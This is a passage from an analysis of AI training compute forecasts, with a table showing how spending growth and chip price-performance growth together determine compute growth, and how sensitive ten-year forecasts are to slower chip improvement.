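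As spending growth slows, growth in training compute depends more on price-performance. The table assumes that performance per dollar keeps growing 49 percent a year. Its last column shows how much longer it would take to reach the training compute expected in ten years if that rate were only 22 percent.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in training compute | Share from chips | Delay if chips improve 22% a year |
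|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 5.2-fold | 24% | 1.4 years |
| 2-fold | 3.0-fold | 37% | 2.2 years |
| 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold | 54% | 3.7 years |
| 3% | 1.5-fold | 93% | 8.7 years |

Slower chip progress leaves developers with about a seventh of the expected computing after ten years in every row. They can make up the difference in less than a year and a half if spending grows 3.5-fold a year, but need almost nine years if it grows only as fast as the economy. An error in the assumed rate of chip progress therefore matters most in forecasts that extend beyond the current spending boom.

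Counting better algorithms makes chips' share of AI progress even smaller. In the figures that Astral Codex Ten takes from Crox, growth in training compute and better algorithms together produce a 10.7-fold improvement a year. Performance per dollar would account for about a sixth of that.

The table treats spending and chip progress as independent, which may be too optimistic. Chip factories have become much more expensive, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that rising investment in them may have driven the improvement in price-performance. It estimates that holding this investment to a constant share of the economy could lengthen a doubling time of 3.5 years to about twenty. Nobody can yet test this on AI chips, because spending on them has not stopped growing. If the argument is right, price-performance growth would slow at the same time as spending growth,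 which is when forecasts of training compute depend on it most.
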